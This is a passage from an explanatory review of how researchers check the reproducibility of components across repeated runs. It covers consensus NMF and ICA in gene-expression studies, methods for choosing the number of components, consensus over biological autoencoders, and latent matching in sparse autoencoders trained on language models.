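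Kotliar and colleagues then scale each cell's usages to add up to one, so they can read them as proportions. In a second fit, they hold the usages fixed and estimate the programs again, this time in standard units of gene activity and for all genes, including those they left out at the start. According to the current software package's PyPI page, *Consensus NMF (cNMF)*, newer versions fit the usages once more from these final programs, which "increases accuracy in simulations."

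### A test with known programs

Kotliar and colleagues tested the consensus programs on their simulated cells, generating 20 data sets at each of three noise levels. Each data set had 15,000 cells of 13 types, with one identity program per type and one activity program. The activity program involved 1,000 of the 25,000 genes. It was active in 30% of the cells of four types and supplied between 10% and 70% of the gene activity in each of those cells. About 6% of the simulated cells were doublets, which are pairs of cells measured as one.

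Besides NMF and ICA, they tested latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a text-analysis method that describes each document as a mixture of topics; here, each cell is a document and each program is a topic. They ran each method 200 times and combined the runs with the same consensus procedure, slightly modified for ICA. For comparison, they also clustered the cells by their true types and put every cell with at least 40% activity-program usage into a separate cluster. This is impossible with real data, so it gives an upper limit on what assigning each cell to one cluster can achieve.

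The main comparison measured how many genes of the activity program each method identified when 5% of the genes it selected were wrong:

| Method | Activity genes found |
|---|---|
| Consensus NMF | 61% |
| Consensus ICA | 57% |
| Clustering by the true labels | 56% |

Clustering did worse partly because it also assigned activity genes to the identity programs of the cell types that used them. Consensus NMF could separate the activity program from the identity programs because it allows a cell to use several programs. With a cut-off of 10% usage, it correctly classified 91% of the cells that used the activity program and 94% of those that did not.

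Consensus NMF's lead over consensus ICA is modest, and the simulation suited NMF. Kotliar and colleagues generated the average activity of each cell as a weighted sum of non-negative programs, as NMF assumes. In real cells, one program can suppress the genes of another, and they acknowledge that NMF cannot represent this. They also set K to 14, the true number of programs, which researchers have to estimate in real data.

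### Why NMF and LDA gained the most

The percentages in the table compare consensus methods with each other and with clustering, so they don't show how much the consensus step helped. Kotliar and colleagues tested this separately and found that it improved the recovery of true programs, most of all for NMF and LDA, which had also varied the most between runs.

This is to be expected, because pooling runs can correct an error that affects only some of them, such as a merge that occurs in 10% of runs, but not an error that they all share. ICA varied less from seed to seed, so the consensus step had less to correct. Repeating PCA would not remove the blends it returns, however many runs were pooled.

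For ICA, Kotliar and colleagues also had to give the components in each cluster the same sign before taking their median. They flipped the sign of every component whose median usage across all cells was positive.

This rule works if most programs are active in a minority of cells. Suppose a component's usages have a mean of zero, with 10% of cells at 9 and the rest at −1. The median is −1, so the component keeps its sign. If a run returns the reversed version, the median is 1 and the rule flips it back. For a program whose usage is symmetric around zero, the median would be close to zero in both versions, and small differences between runs could decide the sign.

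### Programs in real cells

Kotliar and colleagues next applied consensus NMF to 52,600 cells from brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown tissue that resemble parts of the developing brain. They obtained 28 identity programs and three activity programs from 500 runs. Two of the activity programs corresponded to different phases of cell division. The third contained genes that respond to a lack of oxygen, which is plausible because organoids have no blood vessels.

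Their second data set came from mice that had grown up in the dark and then spent zero, one or four hours in the light. Without information about the light exposure, consensus NMF found three programs that followed it. One of these also appeared in a separate data set from mice that had not grown up in the dark, where the matching program had a 0.65 correlation with the original. This is better evidence than recurrence across seeds, because the other data set came from different animals and a different experiment.

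Consensus NMF showed a weakness on a third data set, which contained pancreas cells from four donors. It often found two programs for the same cell type, one for each pair of donors. The difference between donors was in the data, so rerunning with new seeds could not remove it. Kotliar and colleagues recommend correcting for such differences before running NMF, and PyPI lists a tool for this in later versions of the package.

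Consensus NMF remains a standard method for comparison. *PRISM-GEP* (Buznah, Ishon and Shaham, 2026) compared it on 15 data sets with a version of LDA that uses information about which genes tend to be active together. The two performed about equally well on measures of how closely their programs match known biological processes. The LDA method has no consensus step, so programs can reach this quality without pooling many runs. These measures don't show whether another seed would produce the same programs.

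### Rare programs

The main simulation gave all 13 cell types the same frequency, which made their programs easier to find than in most real data. Kotliar and colleagues therefore ran another simulation with 15 cell types and frequencies taken from the mouse visual cortex. The frequencies ranged from 21.5% to 0.6% (about 90 of 15,000 cells), with four types below 1%. Consensus NMF found 13 of the 15 identity programs. Consensus ICA and Louvain clustering, a common method for grouping cells, each found 12.

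When Kotliar and colleagues made the programs more distinct, consensus NMF and consensus ICA both found all of them. Both methods can therefore recover even a rare program if it differs enough from the others.

Consensus NMF can lose a rare program in two ways. NMF minimises the total error over all cells, so a program that matters to only 90 of them may reduce the error too little to get one of the K components in any run. Or some runs may find it, but too few for its copies to pass the filter. If 40 of 200 runs recover a program perfectly, each copy has 39 close neighbours, and the other 21 of its 60 neighbours must come from other programs. Unless one of those programs is very similar, the filter removes all 40 correct copies. The simulation results don't show which of these happened to the two missing programs. A lower ρ would help only in the second case, and would also let through merges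 and splits that occur as often as the rare program.

Kotliar and colleagues advise against using consensus NMF with more than 31 components, the number in their organoid data. In a data set with many very different cell types, large differences between types can hide smaller ones within a type. They suggest clustering the cells first, then running consensus NMF on each group of related cells. They did something similar with the visual cortex data, analysing only the neurons so that differences between neurons and other cells would not hide the activity programs. *Single-cell integration reveals metaplasia in inflammatory gut diseases* exceeded the suggested limit, using 44 components for cells from diseased small intestine and 64 for a broader set of gut cells.

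## Can stability tell how many components to extract?

Users of ICASSO and consensus NMF have to choose how many components each run returns. In PCA this choice matters little, because computing a twentieth component leaves the first nineteen unchanged. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* points out that in ICA and NMF, changing the number changes every component. A run with too few components has to merge distinct sources, while one with too many may split a source or fit noise.

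Repeated runs may help researchers choose K, the number of components. Suppose the data contain ten gene programs and each run returns twelve components. The two extra components have no program left to fit, so one run may use them to split a large program and another to fit noise. The extra components should therefore vary between runs, while the other ten recur. If researchers repeat the runs for many values of K and plot stability against K, the curve should fall once K exceeds ten.

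### Looking for a bend in the stability scores

Kairov, Cantini and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis*, based a rule on this idea. They collected 37 data sets of gene activity in tumours, with 13,027 samples in total. For each data set, they tried between 2 and 100 components, ran FastICA 100 times for each number of components, and scored the clusters with ICASSO's quality index, Iq.

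Sorting the scores at one setting from highest to lowest gives a stability profile. With few components, the scores decline fairly evenly. With many components, a large group has an Iq of only 0.2 to 0.4. Kairov and colleagues fitted two straight lines to all the profiles of a data set, a steep one for the even decline and another for the unstable group. The point where the lines cross is the "most stable transcriptome dimension", or MSTD. It was 29 for METABRIC, the largest data set, and between 15 and 30 for the larger data sets generally.

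The scores did predict which components would appear in other data sets. Across six breast cancer data sets measured with different technologies, components ranked within the MSTD were more likely to have a counterpart in the other data sets. Ranking components by explained variance, or by how far their distribution was from a bell curve, did not predict this.

The evidence for the MSTD as a stopping point is weaker. In METABRIC, ICA reliably found a known inflammation signal only with more than 38 components, so a researcher who stopped at 29 would have missed it. From about 30 components on, a general immune component also separated into parts for T cells, B cells and myeloid cells, which are distinct cell types.

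Extracting more components than the MSTD did little harm. About 90% of the components at the MSTD had a mutual best match in the 100-component analysis. Kairov and colleagues also found that the average stability of all components fell as they extracted more, but the average of the ten most stable hardly changed. The overall average therefore fell largely because the added components were less stable. If 25 components have an Iq of 0.9 and a larger analysis adds 25 with an Iq of 0.3, the average drops to 0.6, although the original 25 are as stable as before.

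### Comparing whole sets of components

Wu, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression*, introduced staNMF, which compares complete runs instead of clusters. Let Cₖₗ be the correlation between component k of one run and component l of another. The dissimilarity of the two runs is

d = (1/2K) (2K − Σₖ maxₗ Cₖₗ − Σₗ maxₖ Cₖₗ)

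For each component in either run, the formula takes the best match in the other run. If all the matches are perfect, d is 0. If each run has two components, and one matches perfectly and the other at 0.6, d is (4 − 1.6 − 1.6)/4 = 0.2. Averaging d over all pairs of runs gives an instability score for each K, and staNMF chooses the K with the lowest score.

staNMF selected 21 as the number of patterns for images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos. The patterns resembled a map of what each part of the embryo turns into, which biologists had made by destroying cells with a laser. Gene networks built from some of the patterns reproduced 10 of the 11 links in a well-studied network. This is good evidence for the patterns but weaker evidence for the number 21, since 20 or 22 patterns might have reproduced the same links.

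In *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied staNMF to three-dimensional images of 4,345 genes in the mouse brain. They bootstrapped the data 100 times for every K from 8 to 30. Instability was lowest at K = 11, at 0.020, compared with 0.04 at 12, 0.03 at 13 and 0.14 at 30. Reconstruction kept improving as K increased, with its correlation to the original images rising from 0.62 at K = 11 to 0.69 at K = 30, so reconstruction error alone would have given no reason to stop at 11.

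Ten of the eleven patterns corresponded fairly well to known brain regions or combinations of them. The eleventh was spread over most of the brain, and Cahill and colleagues interpreted it as noise. So even the most stable K can include a component that appears to be noise.

The score also depended heavily on what they varied. When they changed only the random starting values, instability near the best K was about 10⁻⁹, which is practically zero. Bootstrapping produced nearly all the variation they used to choose K.

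The number chosen also depends on the range searched. Cahill and colleagues did not try fewer than 8 patterns, and the fruit fly example in *staNMF* (Campbell, 2016), a Python version of the method, covers only 15 to 30. A more stable solution could lie below either range.

### A separate test for too many components

In *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021) worked with bacteria. Biologists already know many of the groups of bacterial genes that share a regulator, so the team could check components against those groups instead of relying on stability alone. They used four data sets of 108 to 815 samples and ran FastICA 100 times for each number of components they tried, up to nearly the number of samples. They kept a component only if about 50 or more similar estimates of it formed a dense cluster.

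As McConn and colleagues increased the number of components, merged groups of genes split into groups with different regulators. Most components that appeared at one setting persisted at higher ones. Eventually, many of the new components consisted mainly of one gene, which they took as a sign of over-decomposition.

The OptICA method counts two kinds of component at each setting of the number of components. "Conserved" components have a close match at the largest setting tried. "Non-single-gene" components are those in which the highest gene weight is no more than twice the next highest. Merged components keep the conserved count low when the setting is too small, and single-gene components push the conserved count above the non-single-gene count when it is too large. OptICA chooses the setting where the two counts are equal.

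McConn and colleagues also tried the MSTD. It did not settle on a value for two of the data sets, and on the other two it seemed too low, because the number of components that matched known regulators was still rising. Another common rule takes as many components as PCA needs to explain 99% of the variance. It gave too many components for the largest data set, where 51 of the 179 were single-gene, and too few for another, where it found only about half the possible regulator-matching components. OptICA avoided both problems, although its components' average agreement with known gene groups did not differ significantly from the variance rule's.

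OptICA relies less on stability than the other two methods do. It uses stability to remove unreliable components at each setting, but the stopping point also depends partly on the single-gene test, which is based on knowledge of how genes work. This test can be misleading. Kairov and colleagues found single-gene components in breast cancer that recurred across independent data sets and involved genes known to play a part in the disease. McConn and colleagues found no single-gene components in the *Staphylococcus aureus* data, so the test could not show when to stop.

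OptICA is still used. *Bacterial stress rewires diatom chronobiology and ecosystem function* applied it to gene activity in algae as a baseline, with 100 seeds at each component count tested, from 50 to 200.

### Why the most stable number can be wrong

Different measures of stability can give very different numbers of components. Himberg and Hyvärinen tried five indices for choosing the number of clusters on their MEG data. All five compare distances within clusters to distances between them, but in different ways. For the same 300 estimates, three indices gave 9, 12 and 21 clusters. The other two gave 2 clusters in every experiment, which was useless for a recording with at least four known kinds of disturbance. ICASSO therefore leaves the choice of number to the user.

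Kotliar and colleagues measured stability with the silhouette score. A component's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. They plotted the average score and the reconstruction error against K, and advised against simply choosing the most stable K because doing so can miss real signals. In their simulation, the most stable K was not the true number, 14. A current tutorial for the method, omicverse's *GeneModule Identified*, likewise calls the most stable K a good starting point but not always the best choice.

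For example, suppose the data contain two closely related immune programs and two closely related muscle programs. With K = 2, every run merges each pair, and both components recur perfectly. With K = 3, a run can separate only one of the pairs. If both separations reduce the error equally, about half the runs will separate the immune programs and the other half the muscle programs, so stability falls. It rises again at K = 4, the true number, and falls at K = 5. The plot peaks at 2 and 4, and you can't tell from the heights of the peaks that the components at K = 2 are merges.

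One remedy is to compare the stability with that of randomised data. *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome* did this for NMF on 13 chemical marks that help control gene activity in human stem cells. Stability rose at 4 components, fell quickly, and rose again at 7, where the stability of the randomised data dropped. The paper used 7, the smallest number at which the real data were clearly more stable than the randomised data. This comparison guards against stability that would appear without any structure in the data, but a component that consistently merges real programs could still pass.

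Kotliar and colleagues used PCA as another check. They looked for the number of principal components beyond which adding more explains little additional variance. They argued that the right number of NMF components is unlikely to be smaller than this, because non-negative components are less flexible. They also considered whether the programs at several values of K made biological sense.

The exact choice of K did not matter much in their data. When they changed K by up to four in either direction, they found roughly the same core programs. Raising or lowering K by one added or removed about one program. At higher K, every original program had a counterpart that correlated with it above 0.7.

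There may also be no single correct number. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024), which studies how much the error at each K varies with the starting values, suggests that a single K may not capture all the relevant information in a complex data set. In the example above, K = 2 describes the tissues correctly and K = 4 describes the programs within them.

### Choosing the width of a sparse autoencoder

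For an SAE, the number of components is the dictionary's width, or its number of latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how reproducibility changes with width. They trained TopK SAEs on 3,072-dimensional embeddings of about 90 million texts, produced by a Google model. They then retrained SAEs of three widths with a different seed and paired the latents from the two runs one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also checked which latents had a match in every wider dictionary, up to a width of 131,072.

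| Width | k | Latents matched across seeds | Share matched across seeds | Share matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

A rule that maximised the share of latents matched across seeds would choose a width of 512, the smallest tested. That dictionary has a sixth as many directions as the vectors have dimensions, so it isn't even overcomplete. Maximising the number of matched latents would instead favour the largest of these widths, which had 38 times as many matches as the smallest. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 added 28,672 latents and 14,292 matches, or about one match for every two extra latents. As with the MSTD, the number of reproducible components can grow even as the average falls.

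The decline reflects more than width, since k also doubled at the largest width. Between widths 512 and 4,096, with k unchanged, the share fell by only about five points. Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs of each width with k = 128, and these matched 76.0%, 72.0% and 50.3% of the original latents, so k clearly affects which latents an SAE learns. The amount of data could also matter. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training text made latents more reproducible, and a wider dictionary has more latents to learn from the same texts.

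A deeper problem is that the stability rule assumes the search passes the true number of components, and that instability begins there. Peng and colleagues propose that embeddings are built from a very large, unknown number of basic concepts, and that a wider SAE recovers more of them, starting with the most common. If so, every width they tried could be too small, and stability could still fall.

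Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents left after covering the common concepts, and there are 5,000 equally rare concepts they could represent. If two runs each learn a random 1,000 of these, only about 20% of the rare concepts in one run would also appear in the other, even though every latent stands for a real concept. A dictionary with 4,000 more latents could represent them all. In this case, low stability would be a reason to add latents, while staNMF would favour fewer.

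High stability at a small width can also come from latents that merge several concepts. In the 512-latent dictionary, 91.8% of latents recurred with a new seed, but only 59.2% had a match in all eight wider dictionaries. So at least 32% recurred but had no match in at least one wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary that responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The 131,072-latent dictionary has a separate latent for each.

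Choosing the width therefore needs a second criterion, as choosing the number of components did in OptICA. Peng and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could identify known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. Average accuracy was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of category, far above the width that would be chosen for stability alone. But this test covers only categories that researchers can already label and uses only the best latent for each, so a dictionary could score well even if most of its other latents changed with every seed.

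## What happened when biologists applied consensus to autoencoders and other neural networks?

Biologists also analyse gene activity and mutations with neural networks, many of them autoencoders. The autoencoders usually have far fewer hidden units than inputs, so they compress the data. The hidden units, which biologists often call nodes, also differ between runs, and several groups have adapted the consensus methods to deal with this.

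### An autoencoder that is a form of NMF

Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, show that one simple autoencoder is a restricted kind of NMF. It has a single hidden layer, no offsets, no nonlinear functions and no negative weights. If V is a table with one row per mutation type and one column per patient, the reconstruction is

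V̂ = V W₁ W₂

The encoder weights W₁ combine patients into mutational signatures, VW₁, and the decoder weights W₂ give how much each signature contributes to each patient's mutations. Their product, VW₁W₂, is the formula for convex NMF, in which every component must be a non-negative weighted sum of data points.

The autoencoder was about as reproducible as ordinary NMF. Egendal and colleagues split a set of genomes from three cancers 30 times, fitted both methods to 80% of the patients each time, and compared the signatures from every pair of fits. The average cosine similarity of matched signatures was 0.91 for NMF and 0.85 for the autoencoder in ovarian cancer, 0.86 and 0.88 in prostate cancer, and 0.94 and 0.91 in uterine cancer. On the training data, the autoencoder's reconstruction error averaged more than twice that of NMF.

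To get consensus signatures, they clustered the signatures from the 30 fits and kept each cluster's medoid, the member closest to the others, much like ICASSO's centrotype. So they didn't need a new consensus method to move from NMF to this autoencoder. Other networks have nonlinear functions or several layers, which makes their nodes harder to compare.

### eADAGE: gene weights from many autoencoders

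In *ADAGE-Based Integration of Publicly Available Pseudomonas aeruginosa Gene Expression Data*, Tan, Hammond and colleagues (2016) trained a denoising autoencoder on public gene expression data from a disease-causing bacterium. A denoising autoencoder receives data with random noise added and learns to return the clean version. Each node has a weight for every gene, and most of these weights are close to zero. Genes whose weights are more than 2.5 standard deviations above the node's mean form its positive signature, and genes whose weights are more than 2.5 below form its negative signature.

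The same group later developed eADAGE, which groups nodes with similar gene weights across many such autoencoders and combines them into one ensemble model. Tan, Huyck and colleagues (2017) report in *ADAGE signature analysis* that the ensemble "covered more biological pathways more precisely" than single models. The ensemble also grouped genes from known pathways missing from the databases, and a count of database matches would not include these pathways.

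Tan and colleagues measure a signature's activity in a new sample by averaging the activity of its genes, with each gene counted in proportion to the size of its weight. This doesn't require a decoder, so they use the ensemble as a collection of weighted gene lists, not as a working autoencoder.

The ensemble still contains signatures that share many genes. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training noise causes some of this overlap, but they can't rule out that small differences between signatures are biologically meaningful, so they look for redundancy separately in each experiment. Suppose signatures A and B both respond to a drug. If they remove the shared genes from both signatures and only B still responds, they drop A. In another experiment, both might still respond without the shared genes, and Tan and colleagues would keep both.

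Ensemble models can also differ from each other. In *PathCORE-T*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2018) used ten 300-node eADAGE models built from the same bacterial data. They recorded which known pathways appeared together in a signature and combined these records across the models into a network of linked pathways, without matching nodes between the models.

They tried the same approach with NMF on human cancer data. One run with 24 components gave no statistically significant links between pathways, but ten runs together gave 364. One run with 300 components gave 119 links, 65 of which also appeared in the network from the ten 24-component runs. The shared links had more support on average than the others. Researchers who only want to know which pathways are linked can therefore pool runs without matching components across them.

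### MD-AD: comparing nodes by what they respond to

Beebe-Wang, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Unified AI framework to uncover deep interrelationships*, applied consensus to MD-AD, a network that predicts six measures of Alzheimer's damage from gene activity in brain tissue. They trained this network, which is not an autoencoder, on 1,758 samples, after using PCA to reduce 14,591 genes to 500 inputs. All six predictions share several layers, the last of which has 100 nodes.

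The weights of these nodes are hard to compare between runs because they connect to an earlier hidden layer. Node 7 in that layer may respond to inflammation in one run and to something unrelated in the next, so a large weight on node 7 means something different in each run. Beebe-Wang and colleagues therefore compared the nodes' activations, or outputs, on the same samples.

They trained the network 100 times and scaled each node's outputs to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The distance between two nodes then depends only on the correlation between their outputs, much as the distance between programs in consensus NMF depends only on their cosine similarity. Nodes whose outputs rise and fall together are therefore close, even if their weights differ. They then used k-means to group the roughly 10,000 nodes into 50 clusters and took the medoid of each cluster as a consensus node.

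Comparing activations can merge nodes that would behave differently on new data. Suppose that genes A and B always rise and fall together in the available samples. One run learns a node that depends only on A, and another learns a node that depends only on B. Their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, but their activations have a correlation of 1, so clustering by activations would merge them. Yet their activations would differ for a new patient in whom only A is raised. Clustering by weights would keep them separate, even though the data give no reason to prefer either node.

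Each medoid is an actual node, so Beebe-Wang and colleagues could trace it back to the genes that influenced it in its own network. But the 50 medoids can come from many networks, so together they don't form a network that can make predictions. To rank the genes behind the six predictions, the team averaged each gene's rank over all 100 runs. This needed no clustering, because a given output predicts the same measure of damage in every run.

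MD-AD predicted all six measures better than separate networks did. This comparison tested the benefit of learning the measures together, so it is not evidence that the consensus nodes are better than the nodes of a single run.

### DeepProfile: averaging 600 autoencoders

There is more evidence on the benefits of pooling for DeepProfile, which uses variational autoencoders. These networks encode each sample as a probability distribution instead of a single point. *Deep Learning for Transcriptomics and Proteomics* (Dincer, 2022) applied DeepProfile to gene activity in 18 types of cancer. For each cancer type, Dincer trained 100 networks at each of six sizes, from 5 to 100 nodes, for a total of 600 networks and 26,500 nodes. DeepProfile then used k-means to group the nodes into 150 clusters by their activations, and averaged the activations in each cluster.

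Dincer used these averages to predict which patients would survive for five years, in data that the autoencoders had not seen. DeepProfile did better than PCA, ICA and other alternatives in 41 of 50 comparisons, and better than variational autoencoders of a single size in 42 of 56. The published version, *Deep profiling of gene expression across 18 human cancers* (2024), also reports that DeepProfile outperformed other ways of compressing the data.

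These results show that the pooled nodes are useful, but not that they are useful because they recur. DeepProfile has 150 nodes, while the largest single network has 100, so it gives the survival model more information. Averaging also reduces noise.

Consensus NMF removes rare components before clustering, but DeepProfile and MD-AD do not. Their k-means step assigns every node to a cluster, even one that appeared in only one run. It also ignores which run each node came from, so a cluster could consist largely of near-duplicates from a few networks. As with ICASSO's clusters, researchers would have to count the runs that contribute to a cluster to know whether its consensus node recurs.

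DeepProfile can have another problem because the sign of a node is arbitrary in a variational autoencoder, as it is in ICA. K-means treats copies of a node with opposite signs as far apart, so one pattern could take up two of the 150 clusters.

### MUSE-XAE: a consensus that still works as an autoencoder

Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE-XAE*, returned to mutational signatures with a network that has a complex encoder but a simple decoder. The encoder has three hidden layers and turns the counts of 96 mutation types into a vector z, which holds the contribution of each signature. The decoder is a single linear layer with non-negative weights:

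x̂ = zWᵀ

The weights W are the signatures. They are defined over the same 96 mutation types in every run, so Pancotti and colleagues could cluster them directly, even though the encoder is complex. Egendal and colleagues object that the deeper encoder breaks the exact link to NMF, so the parameters can no longer be interpreted exactly.

Training also penalises the volume that the signatures span. In the earlier example of triangles drawn around a hexagon, this penalty favours smaller triangles. It rules out some solutions that fit equally well, so runs could agree more often even before clustering.

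The procedure bootstraps every genome many times to enlarge the data set. For each possible number of signatures, it trains the network repeatedly from new starting weights. It then clusters the signatures with a version of k-means that, like RAICAR, puts exactly one signature from each run in each cluster, and averages the signatures in each cluster.

Next, it rejects any candidate number of signatures for which the average or the lowest silhouette score is below a threshold. Among the remaining candidates, it chooses the one with the lowest reconstruction error. One poor cluster can therefore rule out a whole solution, whereas consensus NMF discards individual components.

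MUSE-XAE uses bootstrapping, but all its runs train on the same enlarged data set. Its clusters therefore show only whether a signature reappears when the starting weights change. Alexandrov and colleagues resampled the data for every run, so their clusters also show whether a signature reappears when the data vary.

After finding the consensus signatures, Pancotti and colleagues put them into the decoder and freeze it. They then retrain the encoder with a penalty that pushes small contributions to zero. This produces a complete autoencoder that can process new genomes, with a decoder built from the consensus instead of taken from a single run. The retraining step resembles the final fit in consensus NMF, but that fit had no local minima to get stuck in. A new encoder with several layers can still depend on its random seed, even with the signatures fixed.

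On five simulated data sets with 3 to 21 known signatures, MUSE-XAE recovered the signatures better on average than ten other tools. Enlarging the data set up to 100 times made the number of signatures found more stable between repetitions and closer to the true number. The closest competitor, SigProfilerExtractor, also uses consensus, clustering components from repeated NMF runs, so using consensus can't explain MUSE-XAE's lead over it.

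In 2,780 real tumours, MUSE-XAE found 22 signatures and SigProfilerExtractor found 21. The 21 matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so two different models found nearly the same signatures. Agreement was weaker in another set of 1,865 tumours, where the average similarity was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.36.

Pancotti and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat two signatures as the same if their similarity is above 0.80, although two random vectors with 96 non-negative entries have a similarity of about 0.75. If the entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average product of two entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, which gives a ratio of 0.75. When entries can be positive or negative, random vectors have an average similarity of 0, so the same cut-off is much stricter.

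The methods differ most in what a researcher can do with the result:

| Method | Compares nodes by | Consensus component | To process a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| eADAGE | Gene weights | A combined set of gene weights | Average the signature's genes |
| MD-AD | Activations | One node from one run | Run each medoid's own network |
| DeepProfile | Activations | The average activation of a cluster | Run all 600 networks |
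| MUSE-XAE | Decoder weights | The average weights of a cluster | Run one retrained autoencoder |

### What merging can throw away

In *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities* (2020), Way, Zietz and colleagues pooled runs without merging their components. They trained PCA, ICA, NMF and two kinds of autoencoder on three sets of human gene expression data, with 2 to 200 components and five seeds for each setting.

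They first measured how similar the runs were. PCA, ICA and NMF were highly stable, variational autoencoders were mostly stable, and denoising autoencoders were unstable. Their measure aligns two runs with linear transformations before comparing them, so two runs that find the same plane but use different axes count as similar. This may be why NMF looked stable here, even though its individual components varied in the simulations by Kotliar and colleagues. The denoising autoencoder runs differed even after alignment, so different axes for the same space can't fully explain their instability.

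Way and colleagues then counted how many known gene sets matched at least one component. Combining the five runs raised this number considerably, especially for autoencoders. The extra matches came from components that had not recurred in every run, many of which a strict consensus filter would have removed. Some of these matches may be accidental, because five runs have five times as many components as one. Still, the result suggests that some unstable components capture real biology.

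### How these networks differ from sparse autoencoders

The biological networks are much smaller than the SAEs used on language models. DeepProfile's pool of 26,500 nodes from 600 networks is smaller than a single SAE with 32,768 latents, a mid-range width in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The biological networks are also not overcomplete. MD-AD has 100 nodes for 500 inputs, and MUSE-XAE found 22 or 23 signatures in data with 96 mutation types. The largest SAE that Peng and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents for 3,072 dimensions, or about 43 per dimension, which forces many more of its directions to lie close together.

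Sparsity makes it harder to compare activations. The biological methods do not limit each sample to a few active nodes while they learn the components, and MUSE-XAE adds its sparsity penalty only after it has found the consensus. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 64, the average latent is active on one input in 512. On a data set the size of MD-AD's, it would be active only three or four times, too few for a reliable correlation. Language-model researchers can collect far more inputs, but the rarer a latent is, the more inputs they need to compare it.

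Comparing weights avoids this problem. Like MUSE-XAE, an SAE has a single linear decoder, and the decoder directions of two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model lie in the same space. Researchers can therefore compare the directions without running any text through the model.

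## How is reproducibility measured for sparse autoencoders?

To compare two SAEs by their decoder directions, researchers pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. They then set a cut-off for how similar a pair must be to count as the same latent. The result depends heavily on this cut-off and only slightly on the pairing method.

### Two ways to pair latents

Paulo and Belrose pair each latent in SAE A with a different latent in SAE B, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Two dictionaries with n latents each allow n! pairings, too many to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

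The alternative, nearest-neighbour matching, pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B, even if another latent in A is already paired with it. Gerasimov and colleagues use it because it takes much less computation. Paulo and Belrose cite an earlier use in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which averaged each latent's highest similarity into one score for the whole dictionary.

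Suppose latent a₁ has a similarity of 0.95 to b₁ and 0.20 to b₂, and latent a₂ has a similarity of 0.80 to b₁ and 0.30 to b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because this one-to-one pairing has the higher total similarity (1.25, against 1.00 for the alternative). With a cut-off of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds two matches and the Hungarian algorithm finds one.

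Such conflicts rarely affect the result. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both methods. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, 97.8% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both.

The methods can disagree only if some latents in A share a nearest neighbour. Otherwise the pairing is already one to one, and no other pairing can have a higher average similarity. Two latents that both have a similarity of 0.95 to the same partner must have a similarity of at least 0.80 to each other, so latents with close matches can share a nearest neighbour only if they are near-duplicates within one dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such near-duplicates in SAEs trained on a small language model. Latents without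 a close match may share a nearest neighbour more often, but they fail the cut-off whichever partner they get.

### Shared latents

Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They call a latent shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. A shared latent therefore has a counterpart that detects a similar pattern and adds a similar direction to the reconstruction.

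The first test compared two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a middle layer of the language model Pythia 160M using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and nearly unrelated pairs. The average similarity was 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the others.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have had none. Some latents must therefore recur in many SAEs while others almost never do. The overlap between two runs cannot show this difference, which is a good reason to score each latent separately.

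The 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents, four times as many as in the Pythia test. Some of the drop may be due to width, since wider SAEs trained on Pythia also shared fewer latents. Overlap also fell as k increased and rose with longer training. These percentages therefore depend on the SAE and how it was trained, so they aren't a fixed property of the language model.

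The 0.7 requirement greatly affects the count. Ghosh and colleagues used the same definition to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of text. For the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 67% of the latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, but only 2% were strict matches with the reference. Having the same partner in both matchings is weak evidence of a match, however. In another of their comparisons, a latent for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

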